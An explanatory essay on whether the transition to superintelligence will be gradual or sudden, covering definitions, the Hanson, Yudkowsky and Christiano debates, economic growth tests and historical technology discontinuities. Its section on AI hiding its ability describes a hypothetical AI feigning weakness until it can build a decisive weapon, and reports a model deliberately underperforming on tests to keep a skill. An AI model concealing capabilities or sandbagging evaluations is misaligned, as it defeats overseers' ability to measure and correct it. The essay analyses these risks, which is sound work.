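# Gradual or Sudden Takeoff to Superintelligence, and What It Means for Near-Term Risk

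## What do gradual and sudden takeoff mean?

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the transition to it from AI of roughly human ability. Some researchers expect a gradual takeoff, in which each new level of ability follows slightly weaker systems that already affect the world. Others expect a sudden takeoff, in which AI goes, over months or less, from systems with modest effects to one that nobody can match. The type of takeoff would affect how much warning people get and which dangers arrive first.

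The expectation that thinking machines would quickly surpass people is nearly as old as computing. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 guess that such machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism, which he described in 1959 and named in 1965. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) reproduces the core of his argument. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how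 to keep it under control". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended.

The loop in Good's argument, in which AI repeatedly does the research that produces better AI, is usually called recursive self-improvement. An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress driven by this loop. In the passage, Good doesn't say how long each round takes or how much better each new machine is than the last. An explosion in his sense could take a weekend or thirty years, and most of the later argument has been about how long it would take.

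Vinge leaned towards a sudden takeoff. In 1993 he wrote that the change might come "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* he contrasted a "soft takeoff", which takes years, with a "hard takeoff", which takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. From June to December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects their posts. They debated in person at the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, where the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, in what the moderator called a highly unscientific tally. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Takeoff speeds*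 (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano restated the gradual view in terms of machine learning and linked it to a test based on world output. Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the question in 2021.

### Four things that "slow" and "fast" run together

Vinge's hard takeoff combines two claims, that the change is short and that it comes without warning. Later writers added more claims. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists about a dozen senses of the term. Its author began the list after finding that people arguing for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something quite different from what he had assumed. Most of the senses mix four things.

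The simplest measure of takeoff speed is calendar time, the number of days or years between one level of ability and another. But whether a given period is long or short depends on how fast the world is changing. Hanson pointed out in the 2011 debate that a year is a long time in a world economy that doubles every month. The forecaster Tobias Baumann suggested measuring takeoff in "economic time" or "political time", which adjust for how fast the economy or society is already changing.

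Progress in ability is continuous when it comes in small steps. The researcher Katja Grace measures a jump in a technology by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same improvement. If a score had been rising by ten points a year and one new system added a hundred, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. Progress without such jumps can still be very fast. The size of a jump also depends on which past period is used to calculate the old rate. Someone who projected the growth of the 1700s forward would have been very surprised by the 1800s, though the people who lived through industrialisation saw new machines arrive one after another.

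*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on a model of AI progress, distinguishes "capabilities" takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI improves as it passes human level, from "impact" takeoff speed, which is how quickly its influence on the world increases. Laws and habits can delay AI's effect on the economy even after its capabilities improve. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander retells Yudkowsky's example of self-driving cars. AI might be able to drive years before the end of the world, but regulators might still not have allowed it on the roads by then.

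The remaining question is whether one project pulls ahead of all the others. The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate was about this, although people often remember it as a debate about speed. Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve until nobody else could control it. Hanson thought innovations leak between competing teams too easily for that. Although he is the best-known defender of "slow" takeoff, he did not expect slow growth. He has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months, which would be the fastest growth in history. In 2011 he granted that growth could be very quick, then added, "The issue is, how local will it be?"

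These four things often occur together, because a shorter takeoff gives rivals less time to catch up and the economy less time to respond, but they don't have to. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* compares several writers' expectations. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the world changes little before AI reaches a critical level, then ability jumps and one project gets far ahead. In Christiano's, the world changes a lot beforehand, ability doesn't jump, and no project gets far ahead, but there is still an intelligence explosion. The page lists the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as expecting large changes beforehand and no jump in ability, as Christiano does, but a single project that gets far ahead, as Yudkowsky does. Describing Kokotajlo's expected takeoff only as "fast" or "slow" would therefore explain very little of his view.

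### Bostrom's durations and Christiano's doublings

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He cared about duration because it limits what people can do. Governments have time to respond during a takeoff that lasts decades, and developers can test each more powerful system before building the next, but there is hardly time for either if the takeoff lasts days.

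It is hard to decide when a takeoff starts and ends. Bostrom measured from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. That is much harder to reach than surpassing the best individual humans. If an AI passed every living scientist a year after reaching human level but needed another twenty years to pass civilisation as a whole, the takeoff would be moderate by the first endpoint and slow by the second. The starting point is also unclear. Baumann expects AI to overtake people in some fields long before others, in which case there is no particular moment at which it reaches human level. He would rather track the share of economic activity that autonomous AI systems account for.

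Christiano's definition uses neither line. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. A takeoff is fast if the first one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete.

Output that doubles in *n* years grows by a factor of 2^(1/*n*) each year. A four-year doubling therefore means a factor of about 1.19, or 19% growth a year. An eight-year doubling means about 9% a year, a two-year doubling about 41%, and a one-year doubling 100%. At 3% a year, close to the world economy's recent pace, doubling takes ln 2 / ln 1.03, or about 23 years. So even Christiano's slow takeoff includes four years in which the world economy grows about six times as fast as it does now, followed by a year in which it grows more than thirty times as fast.

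AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* applies the same rule to history. It looks through estimates of world output for doublings that happened when output had never before doubled within four times the span, and finds two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled within 4,000 years, and between 10,000 and 4000 BC, probably having never before doubled within 24,000 years. The older case coincides with the start of farming and rests on very sparse records. The Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by Christiano's rule, so a fast one would be more abrupt than anything in the economic record since early antiquity.

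By Christiano's rule, however, a takeoff is neither slow nor fast if world output never doubles in a single year. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* uses the label "no takeoff" for the view that growth will not rise anywhere near that level, but someone could hold that view and still expect superintelligence. Kokotajlo has also warned that people could lose control of events before output shows anything unusual.

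### How smooth progress can look abrupt

A measure based on total output can also hide steady change until late. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so world output is human output plus AI output. Human output grows by 3% a year, AI output triples every year, and the two are equal in year 0, at 100 units each.

| Year | Human output | AI output | World output | Growth over the previous year |
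|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 83.7 | 0.1 | 83.9 | 3.1% |
| −5 | 86.3 | 0.4 | 86.7 | 3.3% |
| −4 | 88.8 | 1.2 | 90.1 | 3.9% |
| −3 | 91.5 | 3.7 | 95.2 | 5.7% |
| −2 | 94.3 | 11.1 | 105.4 | 10.7% |
| −1 | 97.1 | 33.3 | 130.4 | 23.8% |
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 200.0 | 53.3% |
| 1 | 103.0 | 300.0 | 403.0 | 101.5% |

AI output triples every year throughout the table. An economist who had only the world total would see an ordinary economy in year −5, a remarkable boom in year −2, and an economy that had doubled in twelve months in year 1. Growth in the total speeds up, even though AI's growth rate stays constant, because AI output was at first too small to affect the total noticeably.

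This path only just counts as slow. World output rises from 90.1 to 200 between year −4 and year 0, a factor of 2.2, so a four-year doubling is complete by the time the first one-year doubling begins. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was about half of human output, and world output would have risen by only about two thirds over the previous four years. By this test, that is a fast takeoff, even though AI output grows just as smoothly. The dividing line between slow and fast is AI growth of a little over threefold a year.

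The tripling case comes from an exchange under *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, which argues that AI could develop gradually and still have little effect on output until just before it transforms everything. In his reply there, Christiano said that when he wrote *Takeoff speeds* he gave a 30% chance that the world would fail his test for a slow takeoff, and that he had since raised this to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that probability lay in worlds near the boundary, and he gave less than 10% to the far more abrupt scenarios that Yudkowsky's side had in mind. Real economies also depart from the simple sum. Growth is more spread out because people and AI systems produce more together than apart, and because factories and computers take time to build. Heavy reinvestment of AI labour in AI research would make growth more abrupt. The test distinguishes well between very different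 worlds, but small changes in assumptions can change the result for a world near the boundary.

Alexander makes a similar point about ability instead of output. His example is an imagined AI whose IQ triples every year and which outsiders can measure only roughly. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. Historians with the right scale would later draw a smooth curve through both years, but that would not help anyone who had relied on noticing the change as it happened.

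### Why "slow" is the wrong word

As Christiano uses the term, "slow takeoff" implies nearly the opposite of a long wait. The record of his argument with Yudkowsky, in which the two go through *Takeoff speeds* together, includes the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". But people who hear the term for the first time are likely to think of a long wait. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* describes making that mistake for years and worrying that policymakers would make it too.

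Suppose two worlds both reach superintelligence in 2035. In the first, weaker AI systems have been doing a large share of the world's work since 2030. In the second, almost nothing has changed by 2034, and the change all comes in the last few months. People would call the first world's takeoff "slow", yet AI has had more effect there on any date before 2035. Superintelligence might even come earlier in such a world, because developers could use the weaker systems to build stronger ones, but that is a guess about the effect on research and does not follow from the definition.

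One commenter on the terminology post recalled having to tell people that Christiano's sensible-sounding slow takeoff resembled the Industrial Revolution at a hundred times the speed. If that revolution took 150 years, a slow takeoff would last eighteen months. Another commenter thought Christiano had more like five to ten years in mind, which is still fast.

The post's author proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". Others preferred "continuous" and "discontinuous", or "long" and "short". One reader objected that "gradual" still suggests a change steady enough for ordinary people to adapt and keep control. That is a fair complaint about the everyday sense of the word. Its advantage over "slow" is that it describes passing through intermediate stages at any speed, as when someone falls down a flight of steps, stair by stair, in two seconds.

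In a gradual takeoff, slightly weaker systems precede each level of ability and already affect the world, though the whole process may still be quick. In a sudden takeoff, ability jumps so far and so quickly that weaker systems have little effect first. Either kind could leave one project ahead of the rest or many projects close together. The distinction is a matter of degree, since "little effect" has no precise threshold. When duration matters, a figure is clearer than an adjective. Participants in the terminology dispute noted that one person used "slow" to mean more than ten years and another used it to mean more than six months.

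### Takeoff and timelines

AI "timelines" are forecasts of when some advanced level of AI will arrive. Takeoff concerns what happens between one level and the next. Vinge addressed the two separately in 1993. His timeline was that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He then turned to takeoff, asking what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, after it appeared.

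Forecast dates vary widely depending on the capability being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power fall in the 2030s. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some leaders of AI companies expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years. None of these dates shows how abruptly superintelligence would follow.

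Takeoff can be short even when timelines are long. One of the commenters in the terminology dispute imagined that training a superintelligence takes 10^34 arithmetic operations and that training the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10^33, about a third as many. Developers might need many years to afford the smaller training run but only one more year to afford the larger, even if ability rose smoothly with computing power. The same commenter thought it fairly likely that superintelligence would arrive before 2029, after a smooth and short takeoff. The same prediction made in 2000 would have combined a short takeoff with a timeline of nearly thirty years.

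## What are the main arguments for a sudden and for a gradual path?

Nobody has observed a takeoff, so both sides argue from human evolution, earlier inventions, and the effects of large increases in research funding. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates the claim that human-level AI will emerge suddenly from the claim that explosive change will follow once it exists. The two are often made together, but someone could accept either without the other. The arguments from evolution and past technology bear mostly on whether human-level AI will emerge suddenly, while whether explosive change follows depends more on how much AI can speed up AI research.

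### The step from ape to human

Chimpanzees and humans have very similar brains, but only humans build nuclear reactors. Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and again from chimpanzee to human. The first increase changed little, but the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. In the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky argues that natural selection could have added only a modest number of genes in that time, yet those genes made humans competent in fields that none of their ancestors had faced. He concludes that some small changes to the design of a mind must produce very broad ability, and that AI developers could find such a change by chance.

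Alexander gives a rough timescale for this. About seven million years separate chimpanzees from humans, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. If we scale those 500 million years to the history of AI since the mid-1950s, the seven million become about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so reaching human level a year later would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Alexander calls the comparison forced, and there is no reason for the two histories to run at the same rate.

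Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for scientific ability. A chimpanzee's survival depended very little on inventing tools or passing on knowledge, so easy improvements in those skills went unused for a long time. Progress was abrupt once those skills began to aid survival. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years but has no sales department. Its sales leap when it sets one up, but only because it had neglected something obvious. AI companies try to make their products useful at every stage, so they should find such improvements as they go. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* adds that humans may owe their success more to language and shared knowledge than to individual brainpower. An AI trained on human writing starts with much of that knowledge.

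*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* raises the possibility that researchers don't search thoroughly and take a long time to notice big breakthroughs, so unused potential builds up in the meantime. One participant objected that this implausibly makes AI progress more sudden the worse people are at research. The reply was that it depends on how they are bad at it, because slowness to notice a breakthrough makes the eventual jump larger, while people who can't make breakthroughs at all won't produce any jumps.

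Yudkowsky objects that Christiano gives a reason why AI might not follow evolution's pattern, then treats smooth progress as the default without meeting the burden of proof. That is a fair point, and evolution does prove that a modest change in design can bring an enormous range of abilities. But it is much weaker evidence that developers who test and sell every intermediate version would get there in one leap, and Alexander came away from the debate giving the case from evolution little weight. Language models have also developed differently, gaining breadth first and then depth over several generations. In 2021 Yudkowsky described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as competent across many subjects but less deeply general than a chimpanzee.

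### A threshold or a missing insight

Yudkowsky's other favourite precedents are inventions that did almost nothing until they worked. The clearest example is the uranium pile that physicists built in a Chicago squash court. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that split, on average, *k* others, so *n* rounds multiply the activity by *k*^*n*. A 0.2% difference in *k* can therefore determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away. If *k* is 0.999, activity falls to 37% of its starting level after 1,000 rounds and almost to nothing after 10,000. If *k* is 1.001, it grows 2.7-fold after 1,000 rounds and about 22,000-fold after 10,000.

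Yudkowsky used the example of a nuclear pile to argue against the idea that AI that is mediocre at improving itself must come long before AI that is great at it. Alexander found the comparison confusing because nothing in AI obviously corresponds to the neutrons that a pile loses. Any AI that can reliably improve itself is above the threshold in some sense, and the open question is how long each improvement takes.

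General intelligence may depend on a single missing insight. If a partial version of that insight is useless, many abilities would arrive together when somebody completed it. AI Impacts collects the reasons people give for thinking intelligence is that simple, including that evolution produced it quickly and that the mental moves a Go player needs may cover much other thinking. AI Impacts responds that people have invented many simple things before, and few of them caused sudden jumps.

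Christiano called the same threshold "universality", the point at which an AI could, given enough time, learn its way to arbitrarily high ability. He argued that universality would be so useful that designers would accept higher costs or lower speed to get it, so it should first appear in a weak and clumsy form. Yudkowsky thought this very plausible but denied that it would give the world years of warning. He argued that the weak system's owners might give it a hundred times more computing power as soon as they saw what they had, and that it would start with skills early humans lacked, such as writing code and doing exact arithmetic. Their underlying disagreement was about the distance between barely general AI and overwhelmingly powerful AI, and neither had a measurement of it.

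A subtler version of the threshold argument accepts that the underlying progress is smooth. Researchers often score language models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. In the comments that Alexander discusses, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on one such test. The writer Gwern replied that the score doesn't show when useful abilities will appear, because a model with one score may be a toy and one with a slightly better score a useful tool. Someone could therefore predict future scores correctly and still have no idea when AI would be able to invent a superweapon. Christiano responded that he would happily forecast gradual change in revenue, jobs or any benchmark people were already measuring. Gwern is right that smooth scores don't guarantee smooth progress in abilities, but anyone who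 expects a particular ability to jump needs a reason specific to that ability.

Thresholds can also lie in the world rather than in the AI. For example, a slightly better boat may be the first that can reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that if a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceeded 500 metres per second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The buyer would get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would hardly jump. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since they were an enormous advance in explosive power per kilogram but not clearly in cost-effectiveness. But a government at war may care far more about having the bomb than about its price, and cost-effectiveness is likewise the wrong measure for some of the things people fear from AI.

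A related argument is that AI's skills are uneven, so by the time an AI can do every part of a job acceptably, it will do some parts far better than any person. AI Impacts points out that people can usually use the machine's strengths earlier, as drivers did with computer navigation long before cars could steer themselves. But some strengths, such as a computer's reaction time, can't be used by a human driver. So when AI takes over a whole task, speed in particular may jump, even if nothing else does.

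### A new method and the computers waiting for it

If superintelligence depends on a missing insight, a small group might find it. *Foom & Doom 1*, a June 2025 essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, revives an idea common a decade or two earlier. In this "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, a small team takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Byrnes thinks the missing insight concerns the algorithm that the brain's cortex runs. The human brain, which uses about 20 watts, at least shows that general intelligence doesn't need a data centre.

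A reader who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, which lie beneath the cortex, disagreed in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*. The reader argued that the cortex builds a giant predictive model of the world, roughly as today's large language models (LLMs) do, but that LLMs have no equivalent of the regions below it. Human-level AI would then probably look like "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM". If so, the companies with the best LLMs could add the extra parts one at a time, and each addition could be worth selling. Byrnes himself concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare.

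The strongest AI systems have so far come from large companies that spend heavily on computing power, not from the kind of small project Byrnes predicts. This doesn't refute his prediction, which concerns a method that nobody has found yet, but it means his case rests on a theory of the brain, without support from any trend in AI.

A new method would matter more if it could use a great deal of existing hardware at once. Yudkowsky imagines a team that gets a brain-like system to work, then makes it a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips, and runs some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. A more general version of this argument is that finding a good design takes more computing power than training it, and training takes more than running the trained system. Anyone with enough computing power for the search could therefore run a vast number of copies immediately.

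AI Impacts replies that almost all software can be copied quickly. When a company writes a better audio player, it can put copies on millions of machines overnight, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse, so copying just spreads an advance that has already been made. AI Impacts argues that making a system bigger is no more reason to expect a sudden jump, because if extra hardware had always brought outsized gains, developers would have bought it already.

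These replies are convincing for methods that developers already use, but weaker for Byrnes's case. Heavy spending on data centres makes it less likely that anyone can surprise everyone else by running an existing method at a much larger scale. But a new method that needed a thousandth of the hardware could use those same data centres. Idle or badly used computing power can't start a sudden takeoff, but it could make one much larger.

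### AI that hides its ability

Ability could also grow smoothly while its visible effects jump, if AI systems had reasons to conceal what they can do. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to hide 95% of the meaning of its actions would do nothing suspicious, because its operators would notice the rest, but an AI that was sure of hiding everything would act. A small improvement in concealment would therefore change the AI's behaviour completely.

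Alexander imagines an AI that wants to destroy humanity. Its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it expects to need an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best plan would be to spend a year acting less intelligent than it is. Outsiders would see disappointing progress and then a catastrophe.

Christiano's reasoning implies that clumsy attempts at concealment should come before skilled ones and give people warning. Yudkowsky expects the operators to misread the warning. They would see an AI avoiding things they disapprove of and conclude that it was well behaved. Even if they understood the warning, he thinks they would fail to fix the problem and somebody else would go ahead anyway.

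Clumsy attempts have appeared. In December 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately did badly on arithmetic tests after reading that high scores would lead its developers to remove the skill. That is the order of events Christiano would expect, although testers can only report the attempts they catch. A whole takeoff could stay hidden only if nearly every advanced system concealed its abilities at once, including those of rival companies that make money by showing what their models can do. It is more plausible that one dangerous ability would stay hidden, and that could be enough for a disaster.

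### Somebody builds a worse version first

Christiano argues for a gradual path on the grounds that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. If many people want the thing, somebody will make the worse version first, and if that works nearly as well, it will change the world nearly as much. For example, if a company could raise some sum to train an AI able to take over the world, someone could almost certainly have made enormous profits by raising half as much six months earlier for an AI that could only transform it. By the same reasoning, even an AI that could take off in a day should come years after one that could have taken off in a month.

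Yudkowsky accepts that precursors exist but argues that nearly the same technology need not have nearly the same effect. He points out that no cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions a year earlier, and that chimpanzees did not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew 80% slower. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, came before AlphaFold 2, but only the second was good enough to begin replacing other methods. Yudkowsky also asks how much earlier a precursor must arrive, since one that came five days ahead would satisfy Christiano's wording but help nobody.

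Some of these examples support Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. The Flyer was the first aeroplane that worked, but Grace notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that the first planes covered only hundreds of feet, and none crossed the Atlantic nonstop until 1919. Bitcoin was still small and hard to use in 2010. Both inventions started out worse than their later versions, and their effect on the world grew over many years. Christiano argued more generally in 2021 that whether a technology arrives suddenly depends on whether people build the first working model before or after such a thing would be a very big deal. He thinks they usually build it somewhat before.

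The atomic bomb is the one real exception, because its first working version could destroy a city. An AI that powerful in its first working version would have to skip the stage of being merely useful, and AI systems have been at that stage for some years. Those systems don't rule out a different kind of AI that skips it, which is the possibility Byrnes raises.

### Heavy investment leaves few large gains

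Christiano's argument depends on how crowded the field is, because the worse version only comes first if people are looking for it. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, was a sharp break from earlier Go programs. He attributes this to a large laboratory taking an interest in a problem where individual programmers had set the previous records. A field that has absorbed trillions of dollars offers no such openings. Later in his exchange with Yudkowsky, he says that the more people have searched an area, the more work it takes to do much better there, and that small ideas with big effects are rare in industries as large as machine learning or semiconductors.

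Yudkowsky thinks this describes a better-run planet than ours. He argues that much technological progress depends on what the investor Peter Thiel calls "secrets", things that people could know but few do. Even enormous spending can therefore miss the work that matters. Armies had spent heavily on weapons research before anyone built an atomic pile, and many companies were investing in better software when about fifteen people at DeepMind built AlphaGo. Someone could likewise spend a billion dollars on the real path to powerful AI before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it. Yudkowsky also doubted that AI would attract trillions of dollars in investment, because he expected regulation to keep it from earning enough.

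The growth in AI spending has supported Christiano's side of the argument. In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and predicted rapid growth. By 2025 the largest American technology companies were together spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres for AI. But he said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. When spending grows faster than people can use the money well, they may again miss large gains.

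He was also wrong about how quickly competitors catch up. He estimated that Nvidia sold its AI chips for about ten times their cost, expected rivals to erode that margin, and offered to bet that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of TSMC, which manufactures its chips. Over the next four years, Nvidia's shares rose far more than TSMC's. Nvidia kept a large lead even though everyone could see its profits, which should lower confidence that heavy investment always closes gaps between competitors.

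### How often have past technologies jumped?

The fullest evidence on whether technologies improve abruptly comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020. The researchers looked for abrupt advances by drawing on what they already knew, searching online and offering a bounty for suggestions. For each advance, they chose quantities it might have changed, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected historical records of them.

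The researchers measured each jump by Grace's method, in years of progress at the old rate, and subtracted the years since the previous record. They counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred years "large". They called a jump "robust" if they judged, by eye, that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure.

| 38 trends in 21 areas | All jumps over 10 years | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
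|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

Some events produced jumps in several trends at once. Ten events account for all the large and robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the German Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile, and a superconductor that worked at unusually high temperatures.

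These jumps had different causes, and some bear directly on the arguments about AI. The jump in transatlantic speed came purely from a threshold, the range a plane needed to make the crossing. Grace notes that the Wright Flyer, at about 30 miles an hour, was hardly faster than an ocean liner. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. Planes kept getting faster while they still lacked the range, so when they could cross, they did it at four times the speed of the best ship. Anyone who tracked speed and range separately could have predicted the jump. Missiles were similar, since a missile that coasts across an ocean has to travel at several thousand miles an hour.

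Nuclear weapons had several of the features that proponents of a sudden path expect of AI. They used a newly discovered physical effect, needed a critical mass, and received a huge burst of funding soon after scientists realised they were possible. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power. The first atomic bombs had about 4,500 times the power of TNT by weight, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

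Other cases were extreme in one feature but poor overall. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles into the air but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The study found this pattern more widely, with 4.6 jumps per trend for features of products, such as the size of ships, against 0.7 for all other measures. That supports Christiano's idea that progress is smoother in the things people most want to improve, though Grace lists the link between effort and smooth progress as a question for further work.

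The researchers call the 32% in the table a loose upper bound because they picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey by Nuño Sempere, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. If stricter judges upheld only a third of those, the figure would be 8%. These figures cover the whole recorded history of a technology, but a sudden takeoff needs a jump at a particular time, as AI passes human level. Large robust jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, or about 1% over a decade.

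There are reasons to think 1% is too low for AI. Ten years' progress is an enormous jump in a field that moves as fast as AI. If the models of 2025 had appeared in 2021, people would have called it a sudden leap, yet the study wouldn't have counted a jump of only four years. The choice of trend matters too. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating one that fitted naval ships just as well. Jumps also tended to bring faster progress. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump.

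The study included two measures of AI, and neither showed a ten-year jump. One was the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The other was image recognition in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won the field's main contest by a wide margin, although the study had only two earlier years of results for comparison. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but both concern narrow tasks, and the arguments for a sudden path are about generality.

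The study also weakens some of AI Impacts' earlier replies to the arguments for a jump. In its review of those arguments, the group usually answered that the proposed mechanism would produce jumps everywhere, but jumps are extremely rare. At the time, it had verified around five jumps equal to more than ten years of progress. Grace said in 2018, in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, that she didn't find the arguments for a jump very compelling but was probably missing something. Two years later she wrote that jumps, including large ones, were more common than she had thought. They are still uncommon enough that a prediction of one needs specific support.

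### Experiments, regulation and habit

Even a brilliant AI would have to wait for clinical trials to run, factories to be built, and organisations to change how they work. Suppose a new medicine takes ten years, four spent on thinking and six on trials and approval. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the medicine would still take six years, so progress would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology", base a broader argument on delays of this kind. *AGI is not a milestone*, from their site, distinguishes an AI's capabilities from its power. A system's effect on the world depends greatly on the setting that people design for it, so nobody can tell at its release whether it will be transformative. They conclude that AI development has no critical point after which people can no longer stay in control.

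Yudkowsky agrees about the delays but draws the opposite conclusion, that slow adoption would make takeoff look sudden. He says scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and then have to wait for permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change nothing. He argues that useful but limited AI would therefore have little effect on the economy, and the first system to have a large effect would be one that could get around the rules altogether.

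Christiano thinks this exaggerates how uniform the world is. Regulators might block AI in housing or medicine in some countries, but he doubts that every country would block it in factories, solar panels, mining equipment and computers. He also expects the delays to shrink gradually. Today's AI takes a long time to deploy, very powerful AI will take little time, and AI of intermediate power should fall somewhere between. He did concede that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day changed their minds.

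Delays slow the effects of AI wherever people remain in charge and the work involves physical things. They apply much less to software, where an experiment may need only a computer. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability and power are different, but this doesn't fully support their conclusion, because an AI that can persuade people, earn money or break into computers has ways to turn capability into power without waiting for anyone's approval.

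### What would each side count as evidence?

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their 2021 discussion looking for something to bet on. Christiano expected AI to improve steadily in each field until it matched human output. He thought AI would then take about a year, not weeks, to become twice as impactful, and that it would pass through the human range slowly on many tasks. Yudkowsky expected the decisive system to be the first that "ate the real core of generality", and said little about what would come before it. Neither would be surprised by several years of steady growth. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky shouldn't claim credit for predictions he wouldn't make in advance.

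Yudkowsky and Christiano did name some observations that would count for or against their views. Yudkowsky said that if the world economy grew by 10% in a year, clearly because of AI, it would sound much more like Christiano's view coming true. Christiano said it would count against him if AI systems leapt from no value to massive value, or if the solar system was transformed by 2025. He suggested that Yudkowsky should be surprised if AI was a pretty big deal in ten years without being anything like true general intelligence. Yudkowsky said he would be mildly surprised at most, and that self-driving cars and a much better version of Codex, OpenAI's coding model, might exist by then.

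Codex was the most concrete example Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano considered it still useless and forecast "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants". He guessed that its income would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Coding assistants did improve gradually, as he predicted, but income from them grew far faster than he had guessed. The company behind Cursor, a coding tool, was founded after the debate and reported in November 2025 that its sales had passed $1 billion a year.

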